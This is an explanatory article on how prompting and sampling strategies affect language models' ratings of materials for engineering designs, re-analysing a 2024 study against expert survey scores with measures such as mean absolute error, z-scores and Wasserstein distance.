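# Zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought and parallel sampling compared for engineering judgement by language models

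## What the strategies are and how answers to judgement questions are scored

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Its answer to a question depends partly on how a person asks. An elicitation strategy is a way of getting an answer from a model without retraining it, through the wording of the prompt (the text the person sends) or the way answers are sampled and combined. Four strategies recur in the research. Zero-shot prompting means asking the question with instructions but no solved examples. Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples before the question. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking the model to write out reasoning before it answers. Parallel sampling means drawing several independent answers to the same question and combining them.

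When a question has one correct answer, as in arithmetic, researchers can compare strategies by counting correct answers. Competent people disagree on some engineering questions, so these have no answer key. Researchers then have to compare the model's answers with a set of differing human answers, and two reasonable ways of doing this can rank the same two models in opposite order.

### Engineering judgement and the helmet question

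Engineers often use the word "judgement" but have trouble defining it. For *Defining Engineering Judgment*, Clark, Dickerson and Toader (2025) surveyed a panel of 18 professionals, 16 of them academics, in three rounds of anonymous questionnaires. The panel rated the relevance of fourteen ideas from the earlier literature on a scale from 1 to 5. Decision making amid competing demands rated highest (4.88), followed by the application of knowledge or experience (4.82), and creativity rated lowest (3.00). In *Integrating Engineering Judgment Instruction into a Design Course*, Dickerson and Clark (2026) build on this work with a fuller definition. They define judgement as a process in which a professional applies explicit knowledge and tacit knowledge (gained from experience) to a problem, considers the situation, including safety, cost, time, appearance and uncertainty, and reaches a decision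 after repeated evaluation.

A rating records only the end of that process. In *MSEval*, for example, Jain, Grandi and colleagues (2024) asked professionals with experience of choosing materials how well steel would suit a lightweight safety helmet for sport, from 0 (unsatisfactory) to 10 (excellent). Respondents saw a two-sentence brief and a slider for each of nine materials. The brief did not specify the sport, the price, the number of helmets or the shape of the shell. Jain and colleagues call their questions "ambiguous by design" because they wanted respondents to supply the missing requirements themselves.

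Engineers fill in the missing design details differently. Steel is roughly seven times as dense as common helmet plastics, so an engineer who pictures two shells of equal thickness will give steel a low score. An engineer who pictures a much thinner steel shell, or a wire face guard, may score it in the middle of the scale or higher. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection*, Grandi, Jain and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to three language models. They suggest that experts' scores vary because of differences in experience, familiarity with particular materials, and design assumptions that the question leaves open. Two engineers can therefore answer 2 and 8 without either being wrong. The experts' average is a convenient summary, but nobody has shown that it is the right answer. Grandi and colleagues list treating the experts' scores as the truth among their study's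 limitations.

### How a model samples a score

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each token is chosen. The model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

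Temperature is a setting inside the softmax. If sᵢ is the raw score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out.

Hydari and Iqbal work this through for four tokens with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their tokens are actions in a customer-support program, but suppose that the same raw scores belong to the ratings 3, 4, 2 and 7 for the steel helmet. The probabilities below are theirs, rounded. The last two columns, calculated from those probabilities, give the average rating over many runs and the standard deviation, which measures how far single ratings typically fall from the average.

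| Temperature | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 2 | Rating 7 | Average | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% | 3.4 | 1.3 |

The most likely rating is 3 at every temperature, because temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability. Raising the temperature increases the variation between runs. It also gradually raises the average, because the rare 7 becomes more likely, so changing the temperature can shift a model's scores as well as spread them out. This variation doesn't necessarily reflect disagreement among engineers. A model that puts almost all its probability on one rating will repeat that rating at ordinary temperatures, however much the experts differ.

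At a temperature of exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software that offers this setting usually picks the highest-scoring token every time, which Hydari and Iqbal call greedy decoding. Answers from a commercial service can still vary a little between runs, because the provider may group requests differently, use different numerical routines or change the model version.

Many current models no longer let the user set the temperature. *From Data to Theory* (2026), a materials-science study, used GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1 but had to leave GPT-5 at its default because the interface offered no control. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the default value of 1. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7, according to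 its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. Ignoring the setting is more dangerous for research than returning an error, because someone could run the same questions at ten temperatures, see no difference, and report that temperature does not matter.

### The helmet question under each strategy

A zero-shot prompt for the helmet might read:

> You are an expert in materials and product design. You have to design a safety helmet for sport, and it should be lightweight. How suitable is steel? Reply with one whole number from 0 (unsatisfactory) to 10 (excellent) and nothing else.

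Small mistakes in such a prompt can affect the answers. Grandi and colleagues asked for a number "on a scale of 1-10" but then explained what 0 means. A model that took the stated range literally would never answer 0, which would slightly raise its scores for the worst materials.

For few-shot prompting, the person puts solved cases in front of the same question:

> Here are two examples. For an impact-resistant bicycle grip, wood scores 8, glass 2 and steel 6. For a durable medical implant, titanium scores 9, wood 0 and steel 7. Now you have to design a lightweight safety helmet for sport. How suitable is steel? Reply with one whole number from 0 to 10 and nothing else.

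This is shortened from the two examples that Grandi and colleagues wrote, each of which scores all nine materials. The examples don't change the model's weights, only the text from which it computes its token scores. They show the format of an answer and something about how a material's properties relate to a use. Their eighteen scores average about 6.1, and a model may copy that general level whether or not it suits helmets. With only two examples, the choice of examples can easily matter as much as the decision to include any.

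Chain-of-thought prompting exists in several versions. In the simplest, the person adds a request such as "think step by step" to the question. Grandi and colleagues used two separate requests. For the helmet, one request asks only this:

> You have to design a safety helmet for sport, and it should be lightweight. How would steel perform in it?

The model replies with a passage of prose. The other request repeats the question, pastes in that passage as reasoning to follow, and asks for a number from 0 to 10. Whatever the passage contains, about weight or impact or corrosion, is now part of the text from which the model computes the probabilities of 3, 4 or 8. In symbols,

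P(score | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(score | question, reasoning)

where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning the model might have written. A single run draws just one of them. If the passage happens to open with the weight of steel, the score may come out low, and if it opens with strength, high. Chance differences early in the reasoning can therefore widen the spread across repeated runs, even when the model is nearly certain of the score once the reasoning is on the page.

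Reasoning models make the distinction between zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompting less clear, because their makers have trained them to reason at length before answering, even when a zero-shot prompt doesn't ask for it. On some of these models, the user cannot turn the reasoning off. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the model rejects requests to do so, and that users can only adjust how much it thinks through an "effort" setting. Results from 2024 that compare zero-shot with chain-of-thought prompting therefore describe a choice that users of Opus 5.5 do not have.

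In parallel sampling, the person sends the same zero-shot prompt several times, say five, each time in a fresh conversation so that no answer can influence another. If the replies are 3, 3, 4, 2 and 7, a vote gives 3 and the median (the middle value) is also 3, but the single 7 raises the mean to 3.8. The person could also repeat a few-shot or chain-of-thought prompt, so parallel sampling can be combined with the other strategies as well as used as an alternative to them. The answers must be able to vary, because five copies of one greedy answer give no more information than one. How much a vote or an average can improve on a single answer depends on the kind of error the model makes.

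### Two meanings of "parallel"

The engineering papers use the word "parallel" for something else. Grandi and colleagues list all nine materials in one prompt and ask for nine scores separated by commas, and they call this "parallel" prompting. Ying, Grandi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Model Size in Agentic AI*, use the word in the same way. A clearer name is joint prompting, because the model scores the alternatives jointly. For the helmet, the prompt would be:

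> You have to design a safety helmet for sport, and it should be lightweight. How suitable is each of these materials: steel, aluminium, titanium, glass, wood, thermoplastic, elastomer, thermoset, composite? Reply with nine whole numbers from 0 to 10, in that order.

Joint prompting gives one score per material, so there is nothing to vote on or average. The nine scores also depend on one another. When the model scores titanium, its scores for steel and aluminium are already in the text, so it can place titanium above or below them. Asking about titanium alone doesn't allow this comparison. The abstract of the 2024 paper recommends "parallel prompting", but this doesn't mean drawing many answers and averaging them.

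The strategies also differ in how much computation they use. The survey has 144 questions, one for each of nine materials in each of sixteen designs (four products, each with four possible requirements).

| Approach | What the person does | Requests for all 144 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Asks the bare question | 144 |
| Few-shot | Adds solved examples | 144 |
| Chain-of-thought in two steps | Asks for reasoning, then for a score | 288 |
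| Parallel sampling with k answers | Repeats each question k times | 144 × k |
| Joint prompting | Asks about nine materials at once | 16 |

The number of requests understates how much computation chain-of-thought prompting uses, because its replies are passages of prose instead of single numbers. It also leaves out the manual work in joint prompting, where Grandi and colleagues had to correct much of the output by hand because the models did not always return nine clean numbers.

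### Error, bias and rank

Suppose several experts answer one question, expert j giving the score eⱼ, and a model answers it several times, giving mᵣ on run r. The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average distance between a model score and an expert score, over all pairs of the two:

MAE = average of |mᵣ − eⱼ| over all r and j

Bias is the same average with the sign left in, so that scores above and below the experts' cancel:

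Bias = average of (mᵣ − eⱼ) over all r and j = (model's mean) − (experts' mean)

A researcher can then average over the questions to get one figure for a whole study. Grandi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with zero-shot prompts had a bias of −4.58 for steel in the lightweight helmet, its largest underestimate on any of the 144 questions. Because no rating can fall below 0, the experts' average must have been at least 4.58, close to the survey's "acceptable" mark of 5.

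MAE measures the size of errors but not their direction, so it cannot show bias. A model that scored 3 points too high on half the questions and 3 points too low on the other half would have an MAE of 3 and no bias. Grandi and colleagues report a zero-shot MAE of 3.07, averaged over their three models, and write that the models score materials 3 points above the experts. The MAE alone does not support that claim, and their z-scores suggest a smaller overestimate.

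A z-score expresses a model's distance from the experts' mean in units of the experts' standard deviation:

z = (model's score − experts' mean) / experts' standard deviation

The mean z-score for the same zero-shot answers was 0.45. With an expert standard deviation of about 3 points, that is an overestimate of perhaps 1.4 points, less than half of what the sentence about 3 points suggests. Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for the fact that a 2-point error is a worse mistake where experts nearly agree than where their answers are scattered. But positive and negative z-scores cancel when averaged, just as signed errors do, so a mean near 0 can hide large errors in both directions. Z-scores can also fall outside the range of −1 to 1 that Grandi and colleagues give for them. If experts average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, a model's answer of 10 has a z-score of 4.

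A z-score also depends on which responses are used to compute the mean and standard deviation. Grandi and colleagues compute both separately for each combination of product, requirement and material. Ying and colleagues define them over the survey responses for a material, and their definition does not mention the product or the requirement. The groups may therefore differ, in which case z-scores from the two papers would not be directly comparable.

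An engineer who has to choose a material may care less about the scores than about their order. Rank correlation measures agreement in order. Its most common form, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

for n materials without ties, where d is the difference between a material's place in the experts' ranking and its place in the model's. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Over all sixteen designs, the experts' median scores were 8 for titanium, 6 for aluminium, 4 for steel and 2 for glass. A model that answered 10, 9, 8 and 7 would be 3.5 points too high on average and yet have a rank correlation of 1. A model that answered 6, 8, 4 and 2 would be off by only 1 point on average, but it would have swapped the top two, and its rank correlation would be 0.8. The generous model would lead the engineer to the experts' first choice, and the model with the smaller error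 would not.

### Three kinds of spread

"Spread" can refer to three different quantities in these studies. Each is a standard deviation, and they differ in what varies:

- Spread across repeated runs is the standard deviation of mᵣ over the runs r, for one question and one prompt. Temperature acts on this one.
- Spread across questions is the standard deviation of the model's mean score from one question to the next. It is small if a model gives titanium a 9 whatever the product.
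- Spread across experts is the standard deviation of eⱼ over the experts j, for one question. It measures human disagreement.

Trouble starts when a study pools them. Grandi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.35 for all expert answers together and 2.49 for all of GPT-4's, and they describe the models as less varied than the experts. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of such a pool is a sum of two parts:

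pooled variance = variance of the question means + average variance within a question

Experts' answers to the same question vary because the experts disagree with each other, while GPT-4's vary very little at the study's temperature of 0.1. The gap between 3.35 and 2.49 could arise because GPT-4 distinguishes less between designs and materials than the experts do, or only because GPT-4 is one respondent and the experts are many. The pooled figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

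### Why one measure is not enough

Suppose three experts answer the helmet question with 2, 5 and 8. If a model always answers 5, its distances from the experts are 3, 0 and 3, and its MAE is 6/3 = 2. Any other fixed answer does worse. For example, an answer of 4 has distances of 2, 1 and 4, so its MAE is 2.33, and an answer of 6 has the same MAE. Mixing answers can't help either, because the MAE of a mixture is the average of the MAEs of the answers in it. The lowest possible MAE, called the error floor, is therefore 2 here, and it comes entirely from the experts' disagreement.

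The best fixed answer is always the experts' median, which may differ from their mean. If the experts gave scores of 1, 2 and 9, an answer of 2 would have an MAE of 2.67, while the mean, 4, would have an MAE of 3.33. The floor also depends on whether the researcher compares the model's answer with each expert's score or with their average. In the earlier example, the model that answers 5 would have an error of zero against the average of the three experts. The 2024 material study measures distance to each expert's score, so its MAEs of around 3 include a floor well above zero, and the models are not responsible for all 3 points.

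A model that answers 2, 5 and 8 equally often matches the experts' distribution exactly, but its MAE is worse than that of the model that repeats one number. The nine pairs of model answer and expert answer have distances of 0, 3, 6, 3, 0, 3, 6, 3 and 0. These add up to 24, so the MAE is 24/9 = 2.67.

For any panel, a model that draws its answers from the experts' own distribution has an MAE between one and two times the error floor. The floor is the lowest MAE any answer can have. The MAE is at most twice the floor because the distance between a model answer and an expert answer is at most the sum of their distances from the median, and each of those distances averages out to the floor.

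The experts do even worse. Their answers differ from each other by 3, 3 and 6 points, or 4 on average. This average is the expert baseline, and the model that always answers 5 has a much lower MAE. A model can therefore get "closer to the experts than they are to each other" just by giving answers in the middle.

To reward the imitator, a researcher needs a distance between whole distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the least average movement that turns one set of scores into the other. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 it is

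W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, summed over k from 0 to 9

where F(k) is the share of expert scores at or below k and G(k) is the same share for the model. When both sides have the same number of scores, there is a simpler recipe: sort each list, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on upwards, and average the distances. The imitator's pairs are 2 with 2, 5 with 5 and 8 with 8, so its Wasserstein distance is 0. The constant model has to pair 5 with 2, 5 with 5 and 5 with 8, which gives 2.

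MAE averages over every possible pairing, while the Wasserstein distance uses only the pairing with the smallest average difference, so the Wasserstein distance is never larger than the MAE. The two are equal for a model that gives one fixed answer, because there is only one pairing. The comparison also includes a model that always answers 8 and one that picks any whole number from 0 to 10 at random.

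| Model's answers | Bias | MAE | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2, 5 and 8 equally often | 0 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Always 8 | +3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 to 10 at random | 0 | 3.27 | 0.97 |

The constant 5 scores best on MAE, and the imitator scores best on the Wasserstein distance. Someone who needs a single rating to act on should prefer the constant 5, but it doesn't show whether engineers would argue about steel, so the imitator is better for finding that out. Accuracy and faithful spread therefore need separate measures, and a strategy that improves one may harm the other. For instance, averaging many of the imitator's samples would reduce its answers to a constant 5.

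The Wasserstein distance can be misleading on its own. The random model uses no information about helmets or steel, yet on this one question it comes closer to the experts' distribution than the model that always answers 5, because the experts' answers happen to be scattered. Its weakness would show up over more questions, since its answers would be just as scattered where the experts agree, and its rank correlation with the experts over many materials would be close to zero.

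## Scoring materials for sixteen designs: three models against 136 professionals

In 2024, Grandi and colleagues ran what appears to be the first direct comparison of prompting strategies on engineering questions without a right answer. They asked three language models to score how well each of nine materials would suit each of sixteen designs, and compared the scores with those of 136 professionals. They tried zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought and joint prompting, but not parallel sampling. Averaged over the three models, the strategies differed little, with mean absolute errors ranging from 3.05 for joint prompting to 3.37 for chain-of-thought on a scale from 0 to 10. The significance of that gap depends on how much the professionals disagreed with each other.

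### The panel

The sixteen designs combine each of four products with each of four requirements. The products are a kitchen utensil grip, a spacecraft component, an underwater component and a safety helmet for sport. The requirements are low weight, heat resistance, corrosion resistance and high strength. The researchers picked these after pilot studies, looking for designs that would suit some of the materials and rule out others.

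They recruited participants through the research community of Autodesk, a design software company. Of the 139 participants, 136 said they had experience selecting materials, and the researchers kept the 10,544 scores from this group. *Material Selection Using Large Language Models*, a companion paper on the same survey by Jain, Grandi and colleagues (2024), reports that the respondents had an average of 16 years' experience.

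Many respondents did not finish. If all 136 had scored everything, there would be 19,584 scores, nearly twice as many as the researchers received. Jain and colleagues describe the public version of the data, which has 138 respondents, only 67 of whom answered every question. Those 67 would supply 9,648 scores, about nine tenths of the total. The rest averaged about 13 scores each, which is one or two designs. Each of the 144 questions therefore has about 73 scores, so for most purposes the panel of 136 is equivalent to about 70 people.

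### Three models and four prompts

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 (the January 2024 preview), Mistral AI's open model Mixtral 8x7B, and MechGPT, a 13-billion-parameter model with extra training on texts about the mechanics of materials. None of them is a reasoning model, and all three are several generations old as of December 2026. Grandi and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1, Mixtral at 0.75 and MechGPT at 0.4, which they describe as the models' default values. Differences between the models' results may therefore partly reflect the different temperatures.

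The zero-shot prompt used the wording of the survey's question and asked about one material at a time. The few-shot prompt put two worked examples before that question. The table gives all their scores, next to the experts' median for each material across all sixteen designs where the study reports one.

| Material | Example 1: impact-resistant bicycle grip | Example 2: durable medical implant | Average of the examples | Experts' median, sixteen designs |
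|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Aluminium | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Titanium | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Glass | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Wood | 8 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Thermoplastic | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | not reported |
| Elastomer | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | not reported |
| Thermoset | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | not reported |
| Composite | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The examples concern other products, so their scores can reasonably differ from the survey's. But they are a poor guide to how the materials rate in general. Steel does much better than aluminium in the examples, while the experts preferred aluminium. Elastomers (rubbery materials) tie for the highest average in the examples, although the experts rated them below the other two plastics on average.

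In early trials of the joint prompt, at least one model answered in inconsistent formats, so the researchers added instructions to be concise and to cover all nine materials. The joint and zero-shot prompts therefore differ in wording as well as in the number of materials.

Chain-of-thought prompting took two requests per score, the first for written reasoning and the second for the number. The researchers set no limit on the length of the reasoning, and the second prompt introduced it as "some reasoning that you can follow".

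### The results

The MAE, or average distance from the experts' scores, was as follows.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Joint | Chain-of-thought | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.949 | 3.121 | 2.911 | 3.477 | 3.115 |
| Mixtral | 3.243 | 3.234 | 2.859 | 3.314 | 3.163 |
| MechGPT | 3.015 | 3.265 | 3.365 | 3.332 | 3.244 |
| Mean | 3.069 | 3.207 | 3.045 | 3.374 | |

The mean z-scores show whether a model scored above or below the experts' average, in units of the experts' standard deviation.

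| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Joint | Chain-of-thought | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.451 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.821 | 0.536 |
| Mixtral | 0.722 | 0.501 | 0.269 | 0.787 | 0.570 |
| MechGPT | 0.179 | 0.572 | −0.312 | 0.081 | 0.130 |
| Mean | 0.451 | 0.522 | 0.112 | 0.563 | |

(The text of the paper gives GPT-4's mean MAE as 3.155. The four values average 3.115, so this is probably a misprint.)

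Which model is best depends on the measure. GPT-4 has the lowest mean MAE, while MechGPT has the mean z-score closest to zero. Grandi and colleagues decline to name a winner, which is sensible, since MechGPT's mean z-score is near zero largely because positive and negative values cancel.

### How much of the error a prompt could remove

Much of the 3-point error that Grandi and colleagues call large comes from disagreement among the experts, which no prompt can remove. The paper doesn't report the error floor (the lowest MAE that a single answer to each question could reach), but its other figures narrow the range of values it could take.

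The floor cannot be above 2.859, because Mixtral reached that figure with the joint prompt. A closer estimate requires the spread of expert scores on a single question, but the published standard deviations pool many questions. They are 3.35 for all scores and between 2.85 (aluminium) and 3.23 (steel) for a single material. Pooling adds real differences between designs to the disagreement among experts, so the standard deviation for a single question is probably no more than about 3 on average.

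For a low estimate, suppose that the experts' average score varies from question to question as much as GPT-4's answers do, with a standard deviation of 2.49. Subtracting the variances leaves

3.35² − 2.49² ≈ 5.0

for the disagreement within a question, which is a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the experts' scores on a question follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, their average distance from the median is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, and the average gap between two experts is about 1.13 times the standard deviation.

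| Assumed standard deviation across experts, one question | Error floor | Average gap between two experts | Zero-shot MAE in excess of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.7 |

On these estimates, disagreement among the experts accounts for about 60% to 80% of the zero-shot error, so even a perfect strategy could remove only the remaining 0.7 to 1.3 points. The bell curve is a rough assumption, because the scores for some materials have two peaks, which raises the minimum error for a given standard deviation. Anyone can calculate the exact figure from the survey answers, which are public on the data-sharing site Hugging Face as *MSEval Dataset*, under a licence that allows free reuse. The calculation takes the median score for each of the 144 questions, finds the average distance of the experts' scores from it, and then averages those distances over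 the questions.

The third column of the table is an expert baseline, and the models' errors of around 3 fall within its range. A typical model answer may have been about as far from an expert's score as another expert's score would have been. The study doesn't report this comparison, although it is easy to provide when several experts answer the same questions. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), ten experts and GPT-5.4 compared the same 200 pairs of crystal structures. On average, two experts agreed on 86.5% of the pairs, which readers can compare with the model's figure.

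The models can also be compared with simple programs that ignore the design. The experts used the whole scale, and their pooled standard deviation of 3.35 is slightly more than the 3.16 that equal use of all eleven scores would give. A program that answered 5 to every question would therefore have an MAE of about 2.9, close to the best results in the table. A program that gave each material a fixed score, set at the experts' median for that material, would probably have an MAE between 2.3 and 2.8, which would beat all twelve combinations of model and strategy. This second program has an unfair advantage, because its scores come from the same expert answers it is scored against.

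All three models put titanium and composites at the top and glass and wood at the bottom, as the experts did, so this doesn't mean that they lack knowledge of materials. A constant score of 5 cannot rank the materials, but a correct order does little to lower the MAE when the experts disagree this much, and the study has no measure of rank.

A more favourable finding in the companion paper needs similar caution. There, Jain, Grandi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a different joint prompt and averaged its scores for each material over the sixteen designs. The averages fell within one standard deviation of the experts' for all nine materials except titanium. They take this as a sign that the model can capture experts' patterns of thought. However, the standard deviation is about 3, which makes the band 6 points wide on a 10-point scale, so a constant score of 5 would probably also fall within it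 for most of the materials.

### The size of the overestimate

On average, the models scored materials higher than the experts did, particularly steel and the three plastics, but by much less than the 3 points that the paper's wording suggests. With a standard deviation between 2.2 and 3.0, the mean zero-shot z-score corresponds to an excess of roughly 1.0 to 1.4 points. On at least three questions, GPT-4 scored more than 4 points below the experts' average.

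### What joint prompting changed

Joint prompting had the lowest mean MAE, and Grandi and colleagues recommend it. Its mean was 0.024 of a point lower than that of zero-shot prompting. Joint prompting lowered MAE by 0.384 for Mixtral and 0.038 for GPT-4, but raised it by 0.350 for MechGPT. Without MechGPT, the lead would have been 0.21, so the average depends heavily on which models the researchers included.

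The mean z-score makes joint prompting's advantage look larger, at 0.112 against 0.451 for zero-shot prompting, partly because positive and negative scores cancel. MechGPT answered 0 for many materials when it had to score all nine together, and its z-score of −0.312 offset the positive z-scores of the other two models. Averaging the absolute values of the three z-scores gives 0.320, which still puts joint prompting first but cuts its lead over zero-shot prompting from 0.34 to 0.13. The researchers could not tell whether MechGPT's zeros were a malfunction or a sign that joint prompting makes a model's scores more extreme.

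Joint prompting may have helped GPT-4 and Mixtral because it shows the alternatives side by side. If a prompt mentions only thermoplastic, an 8 can seem right for almost any sound engineering plastic, since the prompt includes no better candidates to reserve the high scores for. In a list of nine materials, an 8 for steel leaves little room above it for titanium. The z-scores fit this explanation, because both models gave lower scores under joint prompting, Mixtral by a wide margin (from 0.722 to 0.269). In their 2025 repetition, Ying and colleagues also got their lowest MAE from joint prompting, with the largest model they tested.

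It remains a hypothesis, because the joint prompt also had extra instructions and a different answer format. A researcher could test it by naming all nine materials in the prompt but asking the model to score only one. If the scores fell as far as they did under joint prompting, the presence of the alternatives would be the likely cause.

### Why worked examples and written reasoning did not help

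Few-shot prompting raised the MAE of GPT-4 by 0.172 and of MechGPT by 0.250, and left Mixtral's almost unchanged. Grandi and colleagues suggest that the two examples were too few or the wrong ones. The models' z-scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.72 with zero-shot prompts. With the examples, Mixtral's came down and MechGPT's went up, and all were between 0.49 and 0.57. The models may have copied the general level of the example scores without learning much about which materials suit which designs. If so, examples with a lower average would have lowered the models' scores, and might have reduced the error for that reason alone.

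Chain-of-thought prompting raised the MAE of all three models, by 0.528 for GPT-4, 0.317 for MechGPT and 0.071 for Mixtral. GPT-4's increase was 18% of its total error, but a prompting strategy can influence only the error above the floor. That part grew from about 1.1 to 1.7 points if the floor is 1.8, and roughly doubled, from about 0.5 to 1.1, if the floor is 2.4.

Most of the change in GPT-4's scores seems to have been upwards. Its mean z-score rose from 0.451 to 0.821, equivalent to about one more point on the scale. The wording of the prompts may explain this. The first prompt asks how well a material would perform, without mentioning alternatives or asking for drawbacks. The reply may therefore focus on the material's strengths, and the second prompt then encourages the model to base its score on that reply. This is also only a hypothesis, since the study did not evaluate the reasoning.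 It could be tested by replacing each reply with a passage about the material's weaknesses and measuring how far the score falls.

This explanation doesn't fit MechGPT, whose z-score fell from 0.179 to 0.081. Grandi and colleagues call that result impressive and suggest that the model's specialised training may be responsible. But its MAE rose, which means its answers were on average further from the experts' scores, even though its overestimates and underestimates balanced better.

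These results apply to one two-step version of chain-of-thought prompting, used on models not trained to reason at length. The researchers note that simply asking a model to think step by step might work better, and that a designer might find the written reasoning useful even if the score is no closer to the experts'.

### Scores that hardly depend on the design

Some of the zero-shot scores barely changed from one design to the next. Mixtral usually gave titanium a 9, with a standard deviation of 0.250 across the sixteen designs. MechGPT usually gave titanium an 8, with a standard deviation of 0.342, and GPT-4 usually gave thermosets a 7, with a standard deviation of 0.479.

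Because the answers are whole numbers, these figures are enough to work out the individual scores. Mixtral must have given titanium a 9 for fifteen designs and a score one point away for the other. MechGPT gave fourteen 8s and either two 7s or two 9s. GPT-4 gave thermosets eleven 7s and either five 6s or five 8s. The figures match to the third decimal only if there was one answer per design. Two answers per design, in the same proportions, would have given Mixtral a standard deviation of 0.246. The paper mentions no repeated runs, and this arithmetic is good evidence that the researchers asked each question once.

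Mixtral thus gave titanium nearly the same score for a helmet, a spacecraft part and a spatula handle. Grandi and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to the material than to the design. The near-constant scores support this better than the pooled standard deviations do, because they isolate the effect of changing the design. The researchers mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training, as a possible cause. They did not test this, for instance by comparing a model before and after such training.

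MAE barely penalises this failure. The experts' median score for titanium across all the designs was 8, so a model that repeats 8 or 9 will usually be close to the middle of their answers. Such a model would still be no use to someone who wanted to know which designs make titanium worth its price.

### The largest errors

The study lists GPT-4's largest zero-shot errors in each direction. Since all scores lie between 0 and 10, each error also limits what the experts' average could have been, and the last column gives that limit.

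| Design | Material | GPT-4's mean error | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight kitchen utensil grip | Elastomer | +6.21 | at most 3.79 |
| Lightweight underwater component | Wood | +5.47 | at most 4.53 |
| Corrosion-resistant underwater component | Thermoplastic | +5.37 | at most 4.63 |
| Heat-resistant kitchen utensil grip | Aluminium | −4.21 | at least 4.21 |
| High-strength kitchen utensil grip | Glass | −4.47 | at least 4.47 |
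| Lightweight safety helmet | Steel | −4.58 | at least 4.58 |

Grandi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained no examples of lightweight steel helmets. In some of the other rows, the model is less clearly at fault. Soft rubbery grips are common on kitchen tools, yet the experts' average score was below 4 for an elastomer grip and at least 4.47 for a glass grip that has to be strong. Many thermoplastics resist seawater well, but the experts gave them less than 5 for a corrosion-resistant underwater part.

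The respondents may have had other requirements in mind, such as stiffness, hygiene or pressure at depth. Some may have moved the sliders carelessly, a risk in a survey with 144 sliders. A data-processing mistake may also have paired some model answers with the wrong column of expert scores. The paper contains no evidence of such a mistake, but it would be easy to check with the public data, and worth checking because every MAE in the study depends on the pairing.

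### Temperature and running time

Grandi and colleagues also repeated the zero-shot questions at temperatures from 0 to 1, or from 0.1 for MechGPT, which does not accept 0. The MAE of GPT-4 and Mixtral stayed flat, and MechGPT's dipped slightly at both ends of its range. The z-scores barely changed, except for a slight improvement for GPT-4 and MechGPT at 0.6. The researchers conclude that temperature has no significant effect on the task.

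That conclusion is plausible for average error, but MAE is not very sensitive to the kind of variation that temperature produces. Suppose again that three experts answer 2, 5 and 8. A model that always answers 5 has an MAE of 2. If half of its answers move to 4 or 6, its MAE rises only to 2.17. A model's answers could become much less repeatable with almost no change in the average over 144 questions. Detecting this would require the spread across repeated runs at each temperature, which the study does not report.

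One answer per question also makes the small dips hard to interpret. *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science* (2025) set the temperature of fifteen models to 0 and still asked every question three times. It notes that rounding in the hardware can change an answer even at that setting. Internal routing in models such as Mixtral, which send each token through only some of their parts, can also change it. The slight improvement at 0.6 may be the same kind of chance variation.

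The strategies differed far more in running time than in error. The researchers give these times for GPT-4:

| Strategy | Requests | Total time | Time per score | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 16 | 35 seconds | 0.24 seconds | 2.911 |
| Zero-shot | 144 | 3 minutes | 1.25 seconds | 2.949 |
| Chain-of-thought | 288 | 57 minutes | 24 seconds | 3.477 |

Joint prompting needs a ninth of the requests but takes about a fifth of the time, because each reply is longer. That time excludes manually correcting badly formatted lists, which MechGPT needed most. Chain-of-thought prompting took 57 minutes, nineteen times as long as zero-shot prompting, and gave GPT-4 its highest error. In that time, GPT-4 could have answered every zero-shot question nineteen times, enough to measure how much its answers varied between runs and to test whether averaging them reduced the error.

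## The same material ratings across six model sizes and with a search agent

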